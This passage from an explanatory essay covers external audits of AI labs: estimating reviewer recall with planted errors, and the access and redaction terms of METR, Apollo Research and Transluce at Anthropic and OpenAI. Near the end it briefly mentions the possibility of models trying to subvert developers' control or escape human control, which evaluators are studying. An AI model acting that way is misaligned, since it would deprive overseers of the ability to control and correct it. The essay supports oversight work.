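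Bowkis and colleagues also propose an exercise in which one team plants errors in research papers and another tries to find them with AI help. An auditor could use the share found to estimate s, the share of failures that reviewers recognise. If reviewers found 120 of 200 planted errors, the estimate of s would be 60%, plus or minus 7 points. A sample of 3,000 in which reviewers found no failures would then put the failure rate below about 0.17%, instead of the 0.1% that would apply if they recognised every failure. The 0.17% limit would be too low if planted errors were easier to find than natural ones.

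### Who draws the sample

In the mapping cases, the auditor usually had the whole map. A company's models and records are private, so the company decides how much an outsider can see. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that a team from METR would get access like an employee's. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table gives the main terms reported for the first three. Its sources are the evaluators, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

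| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator can examine | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, with access similar to that of the company's own risk teams | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories and decides what belongs in them |
| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, training records and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
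| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, for four months | OpenAI can request redactions, and what employees say needs its formal confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts, for six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside the company |

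METR's project at OpenAI comes closest to meeting the conditions for a sampling audit. METR will set its own priorities within the training run, so if it gets a full list of the records, it could draw a random sample and estimate how often the model misbehaved. The estimate would apply only to that run.

Transluce will review tests that OpenAI has agreed to show it, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, welcomes OpenAI's programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged. Transluce has the right to report which requests OpenAI refused. It will also give its full findings, including those it can't publish, to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's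 board.

A refusal matters less when the auditor has already drawn a random sample, because the auditor can calculate how much the withheld items could change the result. Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 transcripts, the company withholds 50, and 10 of the other 950 show a problem. The share of sampled transcripts with a problem is then between 1% and 6%, depending on what the withheld ones contain. If the company instead chose which 950 to provide, without revealing how many it had passed over, the auditor could not calculate this range.

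Redactions can leave readers unable to check a conclusion even when the evaluator had good access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered four companies, and the information it hid was unimportant to the conclusions except where the text noted otherwise. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers move faster. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader right than EconoTimes describes for the October arrangement.

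METR's assessment asked how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, not whether they were safe, but it shows what readers lose when they can't see the evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of METR's team put the rate at about twice the earlier pace, and that 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. Scores on a benchmark index gave 1.9 times, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 that covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Readers couldn't see the evidence the team used to settle on two, so they had to trust its judgement.

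Evaluators disagree about what to do with such access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them. One claim Apollo will examine at OpenAI is that models have not tried to subvert their developers' control during internal use. A single confirmed attempt would disprove this claim, but by the calculation above, a random sample could never verify it and could at best put an upper bound on how often attempts occur.

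Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' current claims are too imprecise to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. Cotra would rather evaluators investigated open questions as scientists do and published as much of the evidence as they can. Outsiders could then judge the evaluators as well as the companies, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly evaluator.

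Random sampling could meet some of that demand without revealing many secrets, although this too is an inference. An evaluator could publish how many items were on the list, how it chose the sample, how many items it drew, how many the company withheld, and how many showed a problem. Readers could then recalculate the error rate and its interval. To judge whether the labels were right, they would still need examples of the reviewers' decisions, and companies are more likely to want to redact those examples.
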